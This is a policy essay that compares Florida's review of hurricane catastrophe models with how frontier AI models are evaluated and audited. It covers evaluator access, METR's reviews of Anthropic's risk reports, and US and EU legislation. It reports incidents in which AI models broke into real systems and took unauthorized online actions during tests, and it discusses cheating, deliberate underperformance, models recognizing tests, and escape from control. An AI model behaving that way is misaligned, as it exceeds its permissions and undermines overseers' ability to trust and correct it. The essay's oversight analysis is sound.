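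Hurricane Ian should have provided a better test, because the Commission had already accepted versions of several models when the storm struck. But companies compare Ian's losses with their new versions, after they have seen the losses. Moody's added nearly $80 billion of industry loss data from recent storms, including Ian, for its 2023 model, according to Captive International's *Moody's RMS hurricane model gets green light from Florida*. Verisk did not change its damage equations after Ian, so its comparison for that storm is closer to a real forecast. To test its review, the Commission could ask each company to run the version the Commission had accepted before a storm, using the insurers' property lists from that time, and publish the result.

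*Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, by Pielke, Dowton and colleagues, describes how people judged models in the 1990s by examining the input data and the modelers' résumés, varying the inputs and comparing models with each other. Florida used similar criteria. A 1999 article in WeatherZine suggested a public benchmark made from past losses, adjusted for changes in society since then. A model would have skill only if it beat the benchmark. This would be harder to pass than S-5, the Commission's standard on past losses, because a model can be unbiased and still do no better than a simple average.

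Even a good match with several storms would be weak evidence that a model's estimate of a 1-in-100-year loss is right. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a certain loss at 1%, but the true chance could be 2%. The chance of ten years without such a loss is 90% if the model is right and 82% if the true chance is 2%, so ten quiet years are almost no evidence either way. It would take about 295 years without the loss for the evidence to favor the 1% estimate by 20 to 1. Damage equations are much easier to test, because one hurricane produces thousands of claims from houses of different kinds at different wind speeds.

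Reviewed models are also hard to compare with unreviewed ones, because the big companies sell hurricane models in many states and nearly all of those models go through Florida's review. RMS's two versions came close to allowing such a comparison, but they differed mainly in their estimates of how often storms strike, which a few years of losses can hardly test.

### Is there a true risk to find?

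Weinkle and Pielke think that people expect too much of the models. They reject two common assumptions in disputes about insurance prices, that science can measure the true risk of a hurricane and that this measurement should determine the price. Scientists have many conflicting theories about hurricanes and can't tell from the evidence which is right, so modelers have to choose. Weinkle and Pielke argue that these choices partly reflect which outcomes the modelers prefer, and call the models "politically stylized views" of a problem that science can't solve precisely.

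The RMS dispute illustrates their argument. The company's clients wanted a short-term forecast, it invited scientists who believed that hurricane activity was rising, and the resulting forecast was higher than the historical average. Critics who preferred the historical average were also making a choice, because nobody knows whether the next five years will resemble the last hundred.

Jay Guin, Verisk's chief research officer, probably offers the best reply, though he wasn't writing about their paper. In *The Dynamic Nature of Science in Catastrophe Modeling* (2009), he argues that modelers must decide which competing theories are credible, and how much weight each deserves, before scientists reach a consensus. On this view, modelers can't avoid using judgment, but one who tests a new theory against the data and gives it a cautious weight is using better judgment than one who picks the theory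 that clients want.

Guin's reply is more convincing for damage than for storm frequency. A few large storms will produce enough claims to show that a company's damage equations are badly wrong, but the company may never find out that its frequency of severe hurricanes is off by a factor of two. The Commission can ask for the reasons behind a choice of frequency and reject bad ones, as its experts did with RMS, but several choices may pass. When they do, it would be more honest for regulators to show homeowners the range of losses from all the accepted models than to let each insurer present one model's loss cost as the risk.

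## Who evaluates frontier AI models today, and what are they allowed to see?

Frontier AI has no counterpart to Florida's Commission. In the United States, developers mostly choose who evaluates their models, and each evaluator negotiates what it may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement as a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the evaluator works, what it examines and what it publishes. Some evaluators have gained much more access since that paper appeared in January, but developers still decide how much to give them.

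### The evaluators

Two governments run their own evaluation bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of Britain's science and technology department and tests models from several developers, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both have relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers.

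The best-known private evaluators are METR and Apollo Research. METR, a nonprofit, measures how difficult a task AI models can complete on their own and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden goal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

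### What each kind of access can support

An evaluator with query access sends prompts to a model and reads the answers, much as a customer does. If the model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

Evaluators can also use queries to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose an evaluator sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests for dangerous information and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. But a million similar requests could still produce almost 1,000 dangerous answers, and the test doesn't cover kinds of request that the evaluator didn't think of.

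METR (2026) ran into the limits of query access when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

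A second difficulty is that a released model may refuse to try. If it completes only 2 of 100 hacking tasks, it may be bad at hacking, or it may have refused the other 98. Evaluators can tell which if they get a version without safeguards. Results from that version are also evidence of what somebody could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. To learn how well the safeguards work, evaluators have to test the released version too.

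Testing without safeguards has its own dangers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the evaluation partner's setup gave them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online.

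Anthropic's first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth break-in. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Having to show the evidence to outsiders may have helped Anthropic find its own mistake, as it may have helped Verisk find that it had loaded the wrong storms.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide this reasoning from customers. An evaluator who can read it may learn that a model cheated on a task or failed on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped the group conclude that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

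Such conclusions assume that the visible reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, which an evaluator can't establish from the text alone. METR therefore gave OpenAI, GPT-5's developer, an "assurance checklist" of questions. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the tests and the reasoning weren't misleading, but that confidence depended partly on OpenAI answering truthfully.

An evaluator with a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, inspect the calculations inside it, and retrain it. Retraining is a stricter test than prompting. If a model can do something dangerous after a few hours of extra training, anyone who stole the weights could probably make it do the same. CAISI had this access when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, because DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights. Developers of closed models are more reluctant to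 share theirs. Even with the weights, researchers can find clues to deception inside a model but can't yet read its intentions reliably.

None of these tests can show whether a company follows its own safety rules or how its staff use unreleased models. Evaluators need internal documents and interviews to find that out. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal materials and written answers from Anthropic and spoke with the company's staff.

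METR extended this approach in early 2026 with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. It tested internal models, read their reasoning and reviewed confidential evidence about how the companies control them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

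This deeper access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR (2026) also concluded that, for this kind of risk, periodically reviewing a whole company is much more promising than reviewing one model when it goes on sale. That makes sense because an agent working inside a company can do damage months before the company sells it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

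Anthropic publishes risk reports with its evidence and reasoning about catastrophic harm from its models. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages and covers February to July. One section deals with misalignment, which is when a model acts on goals its developer doesn't want. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

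Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that its models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also argues that severe undiscovered misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if Anthropic is wrong. The claims partly back each other up, because a misaligned model might lack the skill to cause a catastrophe, or might get caught even if it had the skill.

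METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all their conclusions.

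Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well.

The reason matters because it determines how long the conclusion will last. A simple way to break down the risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(model tries) × P(it is able to, if it tries) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries and is able).

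With made-up probabilities of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If a new model is just as likely to try, but its chance of being able to rises from 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is fifty times as high. A low rating that depends on weak capabilities can therefore become outdated as soon as a developer trains a more capable model, even if nothing else gets worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, which makes the "low" rating weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose Anthropic's methods would produce that rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who began with even odds should then be only 54% confident that the risk is low.

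Confidential examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR's reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had too favorable a view of this important safeguard, and could not have known that without METR's review.

The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but had to take the company's description of that evidence largely on trust. Florida's experts would be in a similar position if they read a modeling company's submission, including the secret parts, but never visited the company.

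Anthropic had received similar criticism before. METR (2026) agreed with an earlier report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish these criticisms, but METR could not make the company fix the problems.

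### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

The October review was already out of date in one respect when it appeared, because Anthropic had announced five days earlier that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. They have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

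The closer access soon led to a sharper disagreement. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the danger that AI could take over AI research. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

More access didn't settle the matter, though. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

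### Proposals for professional audits

Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads AVERI, which wants to turn arrangements like these into a profession. He and his coauthors define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and comparison of its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

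Because audits vary so much in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assess particular systems | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
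| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the company more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A high level means that readers can trust the audit, but an AAL-4 audit could still find that a developer's safeguards are terrible. METR's October review looks like AAL-1, since it relied on one company document. The work of the team inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. The levels are only a proposal, and nobody certifies audits against them.

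Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a developer can change its systems within days. To maintain quality, they recommend accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model this body on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

Auditing frontier models may be premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Accountants, by contrast, can check a company's revenue because they broadly agree on what revenue is.

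Cotra's objection is strongest against the claim people care about most, that a model is safe, and weaker against the facts used to support that claim. Auditors could check today whether a monitoring system covers all of a company's AI agents, or whether staff ran the tests they reported, without first agreeing on how much those tests prove.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is largely similar and doesn't require an outside audit either.

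The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outside evaluators test such models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. They also promise to give outside researchers access to the models' reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards.

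The European Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it, including its source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

In the US Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which depend on the developer's size. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September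 17.

Anthropic has been promoting an alternative to lawmakers in a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

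Commerce could then try to block the model, but only by persuading a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report probably wouldn't have come close to meeting that test.

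Safety advocates objected strongly to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Stanciuc that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This is plausible because developers would choose their own evaluators and the law would give them no reason to choose a strict one.

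The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would override so much state law, he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

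### What hurricane reviewers have that AI evaluators lack

AI evaluators have no common standards, whereas catastrophe modeling companies in Florida all face the same standards and fill in the same forms, so people can compare their results. When METR agrees that a risk is "low", it is responding to a rating that Anthropic chose. Another developer could use the same word for a much larger risk.

Evaluators' findings also don't bind developers the way the Commission's votes bind insurers. In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a later version, but it had no legal obligation to follow Apollo's advice. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. The European Commission does have such authority, but developers don't need its approval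 before releasing a model.

Florida also has a standing panel and experts under contract to examine every catastrophe model. The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts can alert regulators to dangerous AI models but doesn't routinely inspect each new one. The UK institute has permanent staff and several years of experience, but it depends largely on what developers agree to show it.

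## Which of these practices could carry over to frontier AI?

Some of Florida's practices already have counterparts in American AI legislation. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly outside audit of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

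The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require similar audits. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill had not left committee by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### Published standards and on-site inspection

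An AI version of Florida's review would begin with public standards and public questions. Auditors would then visit the developer to see the evidence it can't publish. Both the Illinois law and the federal bill support such visits by letting a developer require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, without taking notes, copying documents or removing anything.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has found that modeling companies are "willing to reveal all of their trade secrets" if the information stays confidential and under their control. AI developers might accept similar terms, although stolen model weights could do far more harm than a stolen damage equation. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), technical access carries the highest security risk, but auditors without it can't give assurance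 about the model itself. On-site inspection reduces the risk because auditors don't take any material away.

The standards are harder to copy. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law, including the safety framework the developer writes, so a developer that promises little could get a good report. The federal bill would have a Commerce official set minimum requirements for these frameworks. But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

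Nobody yet knows how to write the common tests that would solve this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about the key risks. Setting a maximum danger score would be premature, but standards could already cover monitoring and record-keeping. Many of Florida's standards also cover methods and records.

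### A standing panel and supervised tests

Florida's experts come from five fields. A panel for AI would need people who know machine learning, cybersecurity, biology, statistics and software engineering, and probably somebody who understands how companies make decisions under pressure. The federal bill provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but they would only advise the Commerce Department on which verifiers to license. The verifiers would be separate organizations hired by developers. Verifiers could subcontract specialized work but would stay responsible for it.

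Qualified people may be scarce. AVERI, an institute that wants to make AI auditing a profession, had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million to pay for 14 staff members, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The federal bill allows for a shortage: developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed one with room for another client. This is risky because the duty would never begin if no organization qualified.

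In a supervised test, auditors would choose the tasks, confirm that the model is the version the company uses, and watch it run. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. An AI model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so one live demonstration would show less than it does in Florida, and auditors would have to repeat the tasks.

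Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Supervision can stop a developer from substituting a safer version of the model, but a model that detects the test could still behave better than usual.

### A public vote and a pass on every standard

The American proposals don't include a public vote like the Commission's. Under the federal bill, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department, and the developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask Commerce to read the original privately and rule on the redaction. This would serve the public better than Florida's sealed envelopes, which only the Commission can open.

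A panel could still hear the secrets in private and then vote in public. But if the vote revealed that an AI developer had failed the standard on protecting its weights, a thief could use that news. Hurricane model reviews don't have this problem, because revealing a bad damage equation doesn't make a hurricane more dangerous. The panel could wait to name the standard until the developer had fixed the problem, but this would keep the public uninformed while the risk was highest.

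The rule that a model must pass every standard also needs changing. Safeguards against AI risks can substitute for one another, and some are unnecessary for weaker models. For example, a developer whose model can't help anyone build a biological weapon doesn't need a filter for questions about building one. A sensible standard would require the filter only once the model's abilities reached a stated level.

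Random error is another problem if each standard depends on a test score. Suppose a model meets 38 standards, but each test has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing it. Its chance of passing every test is 0.98^38, or about 46%. Florida mostly avoids this problem because the experts can ask about an odd result and hear the explanation before they decide.

Under the federal bill, by contrast, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could excuse weak safeguards by promising large benefits, and verifiers would have trouble estimating either the benefits or the risk. A few firm requirements, such as protecting the weights of any model above a certain level of danger, would leave less to argue about.

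### Signed certificates

In Florida, the company's own specialists sign seven forms, one for each group of standards and one for the editing of the submission. Starting with the current round, the engineer who signs must hold a Florida license. The AI proposals place this responsibility on the auditor instead. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report and list everyone who worked on it. Under the federal bill, the verifier's lead partner would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations.

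It would be easy to require signatures from the developer too. The head of security could certify the account of how the company protects its weights, and the person who ran the dangerous-capability tests could certify that the company reported all the results. Someone who must sign a specific claim has a reason to check it first, and an auditor knows whom to question if the claim turns out to be false.

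A signature has less force in AI because the field has no equivalent of a professional engineer's license. The federal bill would partly make up for this by letting the government revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have unacceptable safeguards. But the bill would also protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved that the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Verifiers might refuse the work without some protection, since one claim could bankrupt them, but the bill protects them so much that a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its license.

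### Reporting changes

Florida suspends a hurricane model if an unplanned difference changes the loss cost in any ZIP Code by more than 1%. An AI version of this rule would compare test results before and after an update, but random error would make the rule almost useless.

Suppose a model passes a test of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer systems, 4% of the time. Its update passes 5% of the time. If each version attempts 200 tasks, that is 8 passes against 10. The standard error of the difference is

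√(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points. The measured rise is half of that. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least two passes more often than not, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the update had become more dangerous.

For a one-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual cutoff for ruling out chance, each version would have to attempt

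1.96² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95)/0.01² ≈ 3,300 tasks.

Even then, the auditor would miss a real one-point rise about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Detecting 80% of such rises would take about 6,700 tasks per version.

Florida's limit is also much tighter than one percentage point. A rise in the pass rate from 4% to 5% is a relative increase of 25%. A relative increase of 1%, like the one that suspends a hurricane model, would raise the pass rate from 4% to only 4.04%, and detecting it would require almost 1.9 million tasks per version.

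Hurricane modelers don't have this problem. The Commission finds that a company can simulate enough storms to make sampling error "negligible". The company can also run the accepted and corrected versions on the same storms and houses, so most of the remaining error cancels out. A computer can easily generate more storms, but someone has to design and check each new dangerous task, even if AI does part of the work.

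AI auditors could at least give the old and updated versions of a model the same tasks. Suppose that, out of 600 tasks, the update passes every task the old version passed and six more. If the versions were equally capable, all six differences would favor the update only about 1.6% of the time. Real updates usually pass some tasks the old version failed and fail some it passed, so comparing them would take more than 600 tasks, and adding tasks doesn't help if the test doesn't measure the danger.

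The rule should therefore also depend on what the developer changed. More training, a new tool, a weaker safeguard or wider use inside the company could each require a new review, whatever the test scores. The federal bill partly does this by covering any "substantial modification", such as a new feature or the release of a model's weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But it defines the term as a change in how the developer deploys the model, so it isn't clear whether another round of training would count. The Commerce Department would have to write more precise criteria. In Illinois, the developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

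Auditors should also compare each update with the last version they reviewed, as Florida does. Ten updates that each add one percentage point would take the pass rate from 4% to 14%. With 200 tasks, no single increase would stand out from noise, but the total increase would be about 3.5 standard errors.

### Expiry

For AI, a fixed expiry date like Florida's should be the latest date on which a finding expires. A finding that depends on models having weak capabilities, like METR's about Anthropic's models, should expire earlier if the developer starts using a much more capable model, even if it hasn't released that model publicly.

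Brundage and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. The federal bill combines both kinds of expiry. A verifier would report at least every six months, and would have seven days to send a supplemental report if it decided that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid. But someone has to notice the change that makes a finding invalid. A verifier with continuous access might see a new model in internal use, while one that visits once a year would depend on the developer to mention it.

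| Florida's practice | AI version | Closest precedent | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public standards, with secret evidence inspected on site | Common rules for testing, monitoring and security, with visits to the developer | Illinois audits; federal bill | Little agreement on what the tests should measure |
| Standing panel from several fields | Experts in AI, security, biology, statistics and software | EU scientific panel | Few qualified people, and the panel doesn't routinely inspect models |
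| Tests under auditors' supervision | Auditors choose the tasks and watch the runs | Government and private evaluators' own tests | Results vary, and a model may recognize the test |
| Public vote after a closed hearing | Vote on each standard, with dangerous details withheld | None in the American proposals | A failing vote could help attackers |
| Pass on every standard | A few firm requirements that depend on the model's abilities | Partly, developers' own risk thresholds | Random failures and safeguards that can replace one another |
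| Signed certification | Signatures from the auditor and from specialists at the developer | Lead auditor's signature in Illinois | No professional license to lose |
| Reporting of changes | Review triggered by what the developer changed, as well as by scores | "Substantial modification" in the federal bill | Small changes disappear in random error |
| Expiry | Ends when an assumption fails, or on a fixed date | Supplemental reports in the federal bill | Outsiders may not know that an assumption has failed |

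### Do the differences defeat the comparison?

Florida's hurricane record covers 125 years, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. Five years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 45%, at 95% confidence, and would be even weaker evidence about future models with greater abilities. Any official who certified that a model had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster would therefore be relying on a guess.

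That rules out an AI equivalent of the loss cost, but the rest of the review could still carry over. The Commission can't test storm frequencies well either, but it can test damage equations. AI auditors can similarly measure how often a monitoring system detects planted misbehavior, or how often a filter blocks a known type of dangerous request.

A record of smaller incidents would help too. Illinois will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Starting in 2029, the state will publish combined, anonymous information about these incidents.

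A more basic difference is that an AI model may itself be a hazard, while a catastrophe model only estimates one. If Verisk's model is wrong, homeowners pay the wrong premium, but an AI model that a reviewer wrongly clears could do the damage itself. Missing a fault is therefore more serious, and the tests can be dangerous too, as Anthropic learned when its models broke into real computer systems.

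The comparison works better if the AI model corresponds to the hurricane and the developer's risk report to the catastrophe model. The report estimates a danger from evidence the company won't publish, and auditors can review it as the Professional Team reviews a submission. The comparison isn't perfect, because a developer can make its model safer, while Verisk can't weaken a hurricane.

An AI review should therefore lead to repairs. Under the federal bill, the verifier would recommend corrective actions, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then judge within a week whether the response was adequate. Unlike Florida's experts, AI verifiers would have to say how to fix a fault, so they would sometimes judge whether their own advice had worked. That is a reasonable tradeoff for getting dangerous faults fixed quickly, though a different verifier could check the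 most important repairs.

Frontier AI models also have a wider range of uses than hurricane models. The Commission accepts a hurricane model for one use in one state, while people use the same AI model to write software, plan experiments and give medical advice. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask it to do, so no reviewer could responsibly certify it as safe in general.

The Illinois law and the federal bill already narrow the question by focusing on incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The AI model must also cause the harm by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. This scope is still broader than Florida home insurance, but narrow enough for specialists to divide up.

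The strongest objection to copying Florida's timetable is that it is too slow. A developer that releases a model every six weeks would release about 17 in one two-year cycle, and five between a submission in early November and a vote in mid-June. By the time of each vote, the company would already have replaced the model under review several times. The experts are normally on site for only a few days of that time. A permanent team could move faster, but fully reviewing every release would still be wasteful.

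In his conversation with Rozenshtein, Brundage proposes examining the company instead of each model. A company's security, monitoring and way of deciding what to release probably change more slowly than its models do. This would be less precise than Florida's review, because a good audit of the company in March doesn't show that a model it trains in July is safe. Auditors would still have to examine separately any model that is much more capable than earlier ones.

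### What could be certified?

A developer's risk report is the broadest thing worth certifying. Auditors could check that the company ran the tests it describes, that the results support its claims, and that it left out nothing important. They could certify this even if they disagreed with the overall rating, much as METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while criticizing the argument for it. Readers might assume that certification means agreement with the rating, so the certificate should list the claims the auditors could not support.

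A single safeguard would be easier to certify. An auditor might certify that a named version of a filter, in a named product, blocked at least 99.9% of a defined class of requests about biological weapons. Auditors could test the filter with thousands of requests, including some the developer had never seen. The certificate would end if the company changed the filter, but not automatically with every update to the rest of the product. It also wouldn't cover attacks outside the tested class, which a determined attacker would look for.

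The best match for a hurricane model is probably an evaluation method. Many developers could run the same accepted test on their own AI models, just as many insurers run the same accepted hurricane model on their own lists of houses. A panel would review the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the tools the model gets, and check that safeguards didn't make the model look less capable than it is. The review would serve the whole industry and wouldn't need to be repeated each time a developer released a model.

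Accepted tests would still need an expiry rule, because models become too capable for them to measure, as Claude Mythos 5 did for METR's software tasks. A test could lapse when the best model passed, say, 80% of it. Under the federal bill, verifiers would similarly lose their licenses if new technology made their methods obsolete.

An accepted method would give AI evaluation the comparable results it badly lacks, without requiring anyone to declare a model safe. But it would have the same weakness as the Commission's own review. A test could meet every standard for good design and still fail to predict what happens in the world.

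### What would make developers take part?

Modeling companies go through Florida's review because insurers can't use an unaccepted model in their rate filings. An AI developer doesn't need anyone's acceptance to sell its product, and it can use a model internally without selling it.

Law is the most direct substitute. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company the law covers has just over $500 million in annual revenue, so $3 million is about 0.6% of that. But the law also requires a developer to follow its own framework. If an auditor finds that it didn't, the attorney general has evidence for a case, and the bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

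The federal penalties would be much larger, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that refused to hire a verifier for a year could owe $365 million. One that received a bad report could owe nothing, because the bill itself doesn't fine companies for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then restrict the model for 45 days, or for 90 days after a full written finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The department could renew the 90-day order only with a new finding.

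Both laws could also miss a dangerous model. They define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the federal bill lets the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, more of those models will fall below the threshold.

Government purchasing would come closer to Florida's arrangement. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had used an accepted evaluation method and let auditors check the results. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 directing agencies to set up a voluntary process for frontier models before release. When buying models, agencies could favor developers that take part.

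States could use the same method. The federal bill would override Illinois's audit requirement, but Rep. Trahan's office says it would leave state purchasing rules in place. But a developer could turn down the contract, and might do so if the review could delay a more profitable release.

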